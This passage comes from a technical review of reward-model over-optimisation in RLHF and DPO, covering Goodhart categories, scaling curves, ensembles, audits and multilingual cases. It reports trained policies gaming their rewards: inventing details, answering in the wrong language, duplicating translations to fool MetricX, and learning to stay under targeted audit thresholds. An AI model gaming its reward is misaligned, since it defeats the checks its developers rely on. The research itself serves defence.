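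They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every pair in the right order but left almost no signal on those prompts. The table also includes the gold reward.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
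| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but under the proxies the gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. More accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

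Reward variance correlated with the gain in gold reward after one epoch at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999 across the table's values for the other five, so we can't tell from those five which property made training faster. The artificial reward model separates the two properties, but only by removing the training signal on half of the prompts. GRPO would largely have restored that signal, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group, but Razin and colleagues did not run GRPO in this experiment.

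The 0.83 was the highest correlation they found between variance and gain in gold reward. In four further versions with a 1-billion-parameter policy, that correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41. One of these versions rescaled every reward model to the same average variance within prompts, to check that the result did not depend on the original normalisation. The average of variance and accuracy did better, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 in three versions and 0.29 in the fourth. The experiments support the view that a reward model needs both accuracy and variance, but they don't support choosing a reward model by variance alone.

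*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves a complementary result for REINFORCE, the simple method on which RLOO builds. The expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But the improvement is in the reward used for training, so a reward model whose scores vary widely can just as quickly train the model towards the wrong behaviour.

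### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to response A, and another only to response B, where A and B are equally good. A policy that often writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy that often writes B but almost never A learns faster from the second, even if both policies start with the same average gold reward.

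They tested this by using RLOO to train six policies with four public reward models. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on the English RewardBench, and the other rows give each policy's gain in gold reward.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
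| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B, although it scored 16 points lower on RewardBench than the top model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, though its lead on one of those four is within the variation between runs. A team that chose the top model on the benchmark would usually have done well here.

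RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all six policies, and training with it raised its own score the most each time. It was also the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it produced the smallest gain in gold reward for four of the six policies.

Razin and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO on the three smallest policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was again the best reward model for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but it gave the smallest gain for Pythia-1B. The differences for Llama-3.2-1B were too small to rank the reward models. GRPO removes differences in reward scale, so scale alone doesn't seem to explain why the best reward model depends on the policy.

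### Whose answers the test pairs contain

The Pythia-2.8B experiment also shows that a benchmark can mislead. Of the five proxies, the reward model that never saw the policy's responses in training was the most accurate on other models' responses, at 76.2%, and the least accurate on the policy's own, at 58.7%. The pattern was reversed for the one trained only on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor teachers and tended to cause over-optimisation.

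This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues, who found little benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own responses. The results may differ because the two studies varied their reward models in different ways. Wen and colleagues flipped training labels at random, which probably made a reward model less accurate on every model's responses, so almost any test set could reveal the drop. Razin and colleagues changed which models' responses the reward model learned from, which can improve accuracy on the policy's own responses while reducing it on other models' responses, or the reverse. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so choosing among them is closer to the situation Razin and colleagues studied.

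The mismatch could well be larger outside English, because the responses in M-RewardBench are translations and a Korean policy writes its own Korean.

### A few errors in the wrong place

Even when accuracy is measured on the policy's own responses, it is an average that counts every error equally. Training, however, raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, so it favours those that the reward model overrates.

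In the earlier example of a prompt with 1,000 possible responses, a reward model could order them all perfectly except for putting the worst one at the top. It would get only 999 pairs wrong, so its accuracy would be 99.8%. But a policy trained against it for long enough, with no KL penalty, would end up writing the worst response every time. The harm from this error grows with the amount of optimisation. If the responses are equally likely at the start, best-of-16 returns the worst one 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

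*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives a similar example with three options, in which the option with the lowest true reward has the highest estimated reward. It proposes giving less weight to unreliable estimates, which would help if the team could tell which ones are unreliable.

An error in ranking the top responses can also go unnoticed early in training. Suppose a third reward model, RM 3, scores the best, middle and worst responses from the earlier example 0.9, 1 and 0, so it ranks the middle response above the best one. Neither accuracy nor early progress distinguishes it from RM 2, because both models get two of three pairs right and produce the same gain of 0.05 in the first training step. But as β falls, the gold reward of the exact solution under RM 3 rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 at β = 0.3, then drops to 0.63 at β = 0.1 and 0.50 at β = 0.01, while under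 RM 2 it keeps rising towards 1.

### Three kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Gao and colleagues applied these categories to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If the proxy is the gold reward plus noise, r = g + z, a response with a high score probably has a high gold reward and also a lucky error. Let g and z be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_g² and σ_z². The expected gold reward of a response with score r is then r times

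Cov(g, r) / Var(r) = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_z²),

because independent noise adds to the variance of r but not to its covariance with g. This is the fraction that Wen and colleagues connect with accuracy.

The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions the expected gold reward rises with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

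*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Most of the highest scores then come from the largest errors. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make such errors, and an ordinary test set may contain too few of them to show the difference.

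Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes responses outside the range in which the proxy was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. The policy then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length does not improve them. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to cause most of the decline in gold reward.

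Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then raise its reward by adding words without adding information. Unlike in the extremal case, where length helped up to a point, here length itself never improved the answer.

Causal Goodhart is one way a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher. If longer answers are usually better in the test pairs, a reward model that relies on length will score higher on the benchmark than one that ignores it. But length is among the easiest things for a policy to change, so during training the policy can exploit that reliance by writing longer answers without making them better.

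In a fourth category, adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Writing in 2022, Gao and colleagues left it out because they considered their models too weak to do this, and they warned that their results might no longer hold for more capable systems.

### What this could mean across languages

Neither the theorem nor these experiments deal with several languages, so applying them to multilingual training is an inference. A reward model that understands Amharic poorly might give most Amharic answers similar scores. This would slow PPO and RLOO down in Amharic, and a shared β would also make the policy stop closer to where it started. Suppose the reward model scores the better of two answers 1 point higher in English but only 0.3 points higher in Amharic. With β at 0.2, the exact solution multiplies the better answer's odds by 148 in English and by 4.5 in Amharic.

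Some evidence for a narrower spread comes from the reading-comprehension tests in 122 languages that Son and colleagues used. Evaluators underrated good tests and overrated bad ones in low-resource languages, which narrowed the gap between the average scores of the two groups. The researchers' Language Consistency Index divides each language's gap by the largest gap in any language and averages the results, so a value of 1 would mean that the gap is the same everywhere.

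The index still doesn't measure reward variance, because it uses fixed texts rather than a policy's own answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured how average scores differ between languages, also on fixed responses. No published work seems to measure reward variance by language. It is also uncertain whether a reward model's poor understanding of a language lowers or raises the variance. The model could give widely scattered, nearly random scores, and high variance can occur with low accuracy, as in RM-Gemma-2B.

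A narrow spread of rewards might also come from the policy. If all its Kamba answers are about equally bad, even a perfect reward model will score them similarly.

Where the errors occur could matter just as much. Misjudging awkward translated Korean that the policy never writes would lower a reward model's benchmark score but do little harm. Overrating Korean answers that switch to English could be worse, even if such answers are too rare in the benchmark to affect the score, because a multilingual policy can easily produce them.

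An experiment by Zhou, Resck and colleagues shows how mixed-language text can get around a correction for language. They set separate cut-off scores for English and Hindi so that half of the texts in each language would pass. Then they wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English. A language-detection tool labelled 44% of these as English, so the lower English cut-off applied to them, and the share that passed rose to 75%. The experiment involved no policy, but a policy trained with a separate correction for each language might learn to mix languages in the same way.

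The Korean team could measure reward variance on its own policy without human labels. Razin and colleagues needed only 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the team could do the same in every language it trains on. Finding errors among the highest-scoring answers takes more work, because Korean speakers would have to read those answers and judge whether they deserve their scores.

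## Over-optimisation measured against a known reward

People cannot supply enough judgments to find the point at which training stops helping, so Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model introduced in the first section. They had it label pairs of the policy's answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and scored the policy with both kinds of model during optimisation. Because the gold model supplied every label, a fall in gold reward while the proxy reward rises must come from the proxy's mistakes, not from disagreement between annotators.

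The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, with another 10,000 held back for testing. The prompts also came from InstructGPT, so the results are almost entirely about English.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward was close to

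R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for PPO it was close to

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how fast the benefit wears off. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective.) Under the PPO formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. It returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

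The best-of-n formula is better supported than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using samples of up to 1,000 responses, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 responses, about 10 nats. The PPO formula can't be right near the start, because it implies that the reward initially rises infinitely steeply. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

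PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. Comparing the two methods by KL divergence is therefore misleading, because a best-of-64 sample at 3.2 nats may be closer to its peak than a PPO policy at 4 nats. The methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy reward, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger proxies gave higher and later peaks in the known reward. For PPO, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Small and large proxies are therefore about equally useful early in a run and differ only later.

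More preference data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not. If that threshold still holds, it matters for languages with few human judgments. Wu and colleagues had only 2,627 comparisons for their Russian dialogue reward model. But newer base models may well need fewer, and Gao and colleagues suspected that their finding was partly peculiar to their setup.

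Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of whether model size or the amount of data produced that loss. This would support choosing a reward model by its test results, but all of their proxies came from the same model family and were trained on the same gold labels, so they probably had similar errors.

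### Two languages and one stopping point

No published study seems to have fitted these curves separately for each language. A hypothetical example shows why separate fits could matter. Suppose one policy learns from one reward model in two languages, and the PPO formula holds in both. Let α be 1 in both languages, and let β be 0.4 in language A and 0.6 in language B, where the reward model is less robust. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared a large proxy with a small one.

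| Where training stops | d | KL (nats) | Gain in A | Gain in B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak for B | 1.95 | 3.8 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Peak of the average | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Peak for A | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

If the team can measure quality only in language A, it will stop at A's peak. By then B has lost more than 60% of its earlier gain, although its quality is still slightly higher than before training. Tracking the average of the two languages is safer but still hides the problem, because the average rises between distances of 1.95 and 2.72 while B gets worse. The proxy reward could keep rising in both languages throughout, so it would not reveal the decline in B.

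In the example, the policy moves equally far in both languages, which a real run doesn't guarantee. If the reward model's scores are less spread out in B, the policy might move more slowly there and reach B's peak at about the same step as A's, even though B's peak comes at a shorter distance. To find out, a team would need to measure the gold reward and the KL divergence in each language at several checkpoints. Wu and colleagues' plot can't show this kind of peak because it has only one point for each finished policy.

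### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

The theory treats the gold reward of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy picks responses without any knowledge of their rewards. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when the policy moves by K nats: for any positive number t, the gain is at most

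K/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data set a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses would suit a given prompt, the policy is effectively choosing among about 2pM responses. On average, the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than σ√(2 log N). Putting the two limits together gives

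gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

No method of fitting the reward model can beat this bound. The paper also constructs a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of it, by comparing every pair in a small set of responses. An ordinary preference dataset isn't built this way and may fall further short of the bound.

If the theory is right, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Moving the policy beyond that budget brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. In Wu and colleagues' dialogue data, English had about eight times as many comparisons as Russian. With everything else equal, Russian would support a budget about 2 nats smaller, and √log M would be only 11% lower. But other factors are rarely equal. For example, the base model may process Russian less well, and the formula doesn't account for that.

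To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives higher-scoring responses more weight and so approximates the exact solution of KL-penalised training.

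The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels matched the gold reward and about 0.95 to 0.96 when random noise changed a third of them. A straight line in M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.57 for the smallest proxy.

The square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M reached an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. Each fit uses ten reward models, and the two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. The experiment does show that returns diminish very quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

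Three features of the design limit how far the law applies. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the benefit of larger datasets may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The researchers also trained no policy by reinforcement learning and scored only responses from the starting model, so the experiment leaves out responses that a long PPO run might find but the starting model would almost never write. Finally, all the prompts were in English.

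### DPO over-optimises too

Much of the multilingual evidence comes from DPO, so it matters how far DPO can optimise a model before making it worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise English Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They repeated each run with seven KL coefficients and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

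As the policies moved further from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. With loose KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised at all. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation.

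GPT-4 didn't label the training data, so its judgments are not strictly a gold reward. Some of the decline might reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the human annotators, but this wouldn't easily explain why GPT-4 preferred an earlier checkpoint of the same run.

The cause is that the DPO loss does not constrain the total probability of unrated responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives the first two responses 50% probability each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the unrated response 98%. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference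 pair and saw probability move to sequences that were not in the data. In a multilingual run, an unrated response could mix languages.

A policy trained with DPO also defines an implicit reward, whose accuracy on preference pairs is easy to check during training. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the win rate, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop training.

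Hong et al. and Anugraha et al. each compared reward models by the DPO policies they produced. If either team evaluated only the finished policy, a reward model whose policy peaked higher but earlier could have looked worse than it was. Multilingual DPO can avoid over-optimisation, though. Dang et al.'s DPO policy kept improving with more data, perhaps because their KL coefficient of 0.5 kept it close to the starting model.

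### Equal accuracy, different policies

Reward models with similar test accuracy can behave quite differently once a policy optimises against them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same English summarisation preferences. They started from five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, and fine-tuned each copy five times. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Each model also scored the summaries it chose much higher than the other models did.

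Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, controlled for proxy accuracy. They trained one proxy from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3.2 on the same pool of preferences, but gave the stronger Qwen model less data so that both reached 79.8% accuracy. They then used each proxy to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy with RLOO. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models.

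They measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward didn't confirm,

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward),

with both rewards on the same standardised scale. They also asked each policy 300 factual questions and about 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels.

| Policy | Proxy | Unconfirmed share of gain (%) | Factual questions answered correctly (%) | Details invented about non-existent things (%) |
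|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before RLOO | – | 41 | 83 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41 | 35 | 97 |
| Qwen | Llama | 43 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama | Before RLOO | – | 35 | 95 |
| Llama | Qwen | 61 | 30 | 100 |
| Llama | Llama | 66 | 2 | 30 |

The unconfirmed share depended mainly on the policy, but the kind of bad behaviour depended on the proxy. Policies trained on the Qwen proxy, which rewarded confident detail, made things up almost every time. Policies trained on the Llama proxy, which rewarded a show of diligence, mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy answered only 2% of ordinary factual questions correctly.

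On the regular evaluation prompts, the gold reward levelled off and fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. These prompts rarely include unanswerable questions, so the invented details would hardly affect the gold curve. A multilingual team faces the same risk if its evaluation prompts include little Korean, or only translated requests that Korean users would seldom make.

### KL penalties and early stopping

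*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a paper on training models for lower-resource languages, describes a KL penalty as the most common way to limit the exploitation of a reward model. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL coefficients and compared them at the same KL divergence. They found that the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. It also made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

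To time early stopping well, a team has to measure real quality during training, whereas it can set a penalty in advance. But a penalty that is too strong prevents some of the possible improvement. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, avoiding over-optimisation with a single reward model required a penalty coefficient of 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse than it could have been.

The runs by Wang and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty can prevent the largest falls in gold reward. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, the gold reward fell by at most 0.007 standard deviations from its peak, compared with 0.067 at a coefficient of 0.001. But the penalty didn't make the reward model more accurate. In the one run they describe in detail, at a coefficient of 0.005, the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600, and nearly all the later proxy gain was illusory.

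In the two-language example, a single penalty coefficient has the same weakness as a single stopping point. The team could apply a stronger penalty to prompts in language B, but it would need a measure of quality in B to know how strong to make it.

Another option is to retrain the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of total distance d into k equal parts, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. In language B, retraining once, halfway to a distance of 4.48, would raise the gain from 0.45 to 2.31. This estimate is surely optimistic, because the formula assumes that the second half of the run gains as much as the first, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Retraining would also require new comparisons in language B, where they are probably hardest to get.

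### Ensembles and shared errors

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Mean optimisation takes the average score, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average minus a multiple of the variance.

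Suppose the five proxies score one answer 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and all score a second answer 2. The averages are 3 and 2, so mean optimisation favours the first answer. The lowest scores are 0 and 2, so worst-case optimisation favours the second. Subtracting half the variance from each average also gives 0 and 2, which again favours the second.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and small Pythia proxies, and flipped a quarter of the training labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n and clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. With noisy labels, it was up to about 75% higher, though their abstract puts the largest improvement at 70%. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation under best-of-n, but the plain average did when labels were noisy.

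Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times as large. Four or five proxies were enough for most of the benefit.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. They measured win rates over the starting policy using a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. On summarisation with best-of-n, the average win rate was 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

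Under PPO, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more over-optimisation when they used PaLM 2 as the judge instead. PaLM 2 hadn't been trained on the same preference data, so it was less likely to share the reward models' errors. A team that checks its policy with another reward model trained on its own data may miss some of the over-optimisation.

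Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summarisation models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline responses but poorly for responses unlike the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

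A little algebra shows why more members don't help. Write the score from member i as

r_i = g + b + e_i,

where g is the gold reward, b is an error that all members share, and e_i is an independent error. Averaging k members divides the variance of the independent part by k but leaves b unchanged. Taking the lowest score or penalising the variance doesn't remove b either, because the members agree on it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a corresponding result for policies: with unbiased reward models, a growing ensemble leads to the policy that the gold reward would produce, but with a common bias it leads to the policy that suits the biased average.

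Language offsets may well be an error that reward models share. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to text in languages with less web data. An ensemble of such models would probably keep much of that tendency, and the members' agreement could make the skewed scores look reliable.

### Outliers, audits and calibration

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove misleading features from the reward model itself. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Training encourages the vector to predict human preferences and penalises it for carrying any other information about the response. The team found that responses GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting policy's responses in this vector space, so they replaced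 the usual KL penalty with a penalty on that distance, called IBL.

The table compares policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against policies trained in other ways, all starting from Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 was the judge, and each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
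| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |
| InfoRM without IBL | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |

The method beat every alternative, including the ensemble. On helpfulness prompts, most of the improvement came from the reward model, and the distance penalty added little. The KL penalty made the standard policy perform much better against the method on harmlessness prompts and slightly worse on helpfulness prompts. The best KL coefficient therefore seems to vary with the kind of prompt, and it might also vary with language.

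GPT-4, rather than a gold reward, decided the winners in these results, and it also identified the exploitative responses. Miao and colleagues' IBL penalty would probably need a separate reference set for each language, because good Korean answers might count as outliers if most of the starting policy's responses were in English.

Wang and colleagues tested random audits. An audit, which happens with probability p, replaces an answer's proxy reward with its gold reward and subtracts a penalty. The penalty is F for every point by which the proxy overrated the answer beyond a tolerance. Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, the tolerance is 1 and F is 5. If audited, it receives 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = −2. If p is 0.1, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. An answer with a reward of 1.7 on both scales therefore has a higher expected reward, although the proxy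 alone would rank it lower.

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. When Wang and colleagues raised the audit rate from 2% to 20% while holding the expected fine p × F constant, the policy's win rate rose by about 4 points. Rare audits with large fines barely improved on no audits. Random audits were as efficient per audit as those targeting suspicious answers, and there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold when audits were targeted.

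A run as long as their main ones, with 600 steps of 512 answers, would need about 61,000 gold scores at an audit rate of 20%. A larger reward model could supply that many, but Korean speakers could not, so the method depends on an automatic judge that is more reliable in Korean than the proxy.

For methods that adjust a model's output without training it, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes using only a small number of calibration prompts with known gold rewards to choose how much weight to give the reward model. A multilingual team could choose that weight separately for each language. In the two-language example, this would allow stronger optimisation in A than in B, if the calibration answers in B had trustworthy scores.

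## Reward exploitation in multilingual training, and attempted remedies

Most multilingual projects have no gold reward to plot against the proxy, so they notice trouble through signs such as a falling score, answers in the wrong language or poor ratings from native speakers. Exploitation is only one possible cause of these signs. To establish that it is the cause, a team has to show that the policy moved towards responses that the reward overrates.

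### A reward that peaked and fell

Zhang and colleagues report reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) in a GRPO run on cultural questions and general requests in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The policy was the same Tülu 3 model as in their main comparison, but the reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model prompted to judge answers. The average training reward rose until about step 100 of 250, then dropped steeply. The reward on validation prompts from BLEnD also fell. The policy's entropy rose from about step 50, meaning its word choice became more random.

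Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy found a loophole and collected reward with simple, repetitive or random answers, but they show no examples of such answers. The curves don't fit this explanation well, because exploiting a loophole should raise the proxy reward, and here it fell. Zhang and colleagues also read the lower validation reward as a sign of overfitting, but the validation questions may just be harder.

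Unstable training could produce the same curves. GRPO amplifies small differences between scores, so if a judge's scores for similar answers differ mostly by chance, the policy updates will be partly random. The length of the run is also unclear. One pass through the 15,000 prompts at the stated batch size of 256 would take 59 steps. Either each batch included several responses per prompt, or the policy saw every prompt about four times.

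One separate test by Zhang and colleagues does favour the exploitation explanation. They edited answers about the three cultures. One edit changed the central idea, for instance by replacing Chinese collectivism with individualism. The others kept the idea but removed the culture's name, switched the language or rephrased the text. The weaker models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reacted more to these surface edits than to the change of meaning. A policy could probably exploit such a judge, but we would need to read the answers from step 250 to know whether this one did.

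Zhang and colleagues only suggest remedies for this run, such as redesigning the reward. Keeping the checkpoint from step 100 would have avoided the decline whatever its cause. They also trained a better judge from the same Qwen model by having it write out cultural criteria before its verdict. Its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on three languages of CARB, but only from 77.1% to 80.4% on M-RewardBench. Nearly half of the training data came from examples they had set aside while building CARB, which probably explains part of the difference. Repeating the GRPO run with this judge would be a good test of whether the original judge caused the decline.

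### Holes in a translation metric

The clearest documented case of exploitation comes from machine translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation into low-resource languages using only untranslated text. Their reward was MetricX, a neural network that scores a translation against its source sentence from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. They used GRPO to train several models, including LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model built for translation.

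With MetricX as the only reward, the share of LLaMAX's translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. MetricX receives the source sentence and the translation but not the name of the target language, so it can't penalise a good translation for being in the wrong language. In one example, it gave −2.4 to a good Korean translation when the request was for Chinese. It gave −3.1 to an English paraphrase of the English source, and −2.1 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes being able to focus on training.

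A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a human reference, which normally follows the translation in its input, so it treated the second copy as the reference. By the end of training the small model did this every time, while the larger models never did.

The remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks. A translation in the wrong language gets −25. Any other translation gets

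MetricX(x,y) + 20 · 2A/(m + n),

where m and n are the numbers of words in the source and the translation, and A is the number of word pairs that an embedding model matches between them. Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine matches. The second term is then 18. If the policy pads the translation to 16 words without adding matches, the term drops to 13.8. MetricX would have to raise its score by more than 4 points to make the padding worthwhile.

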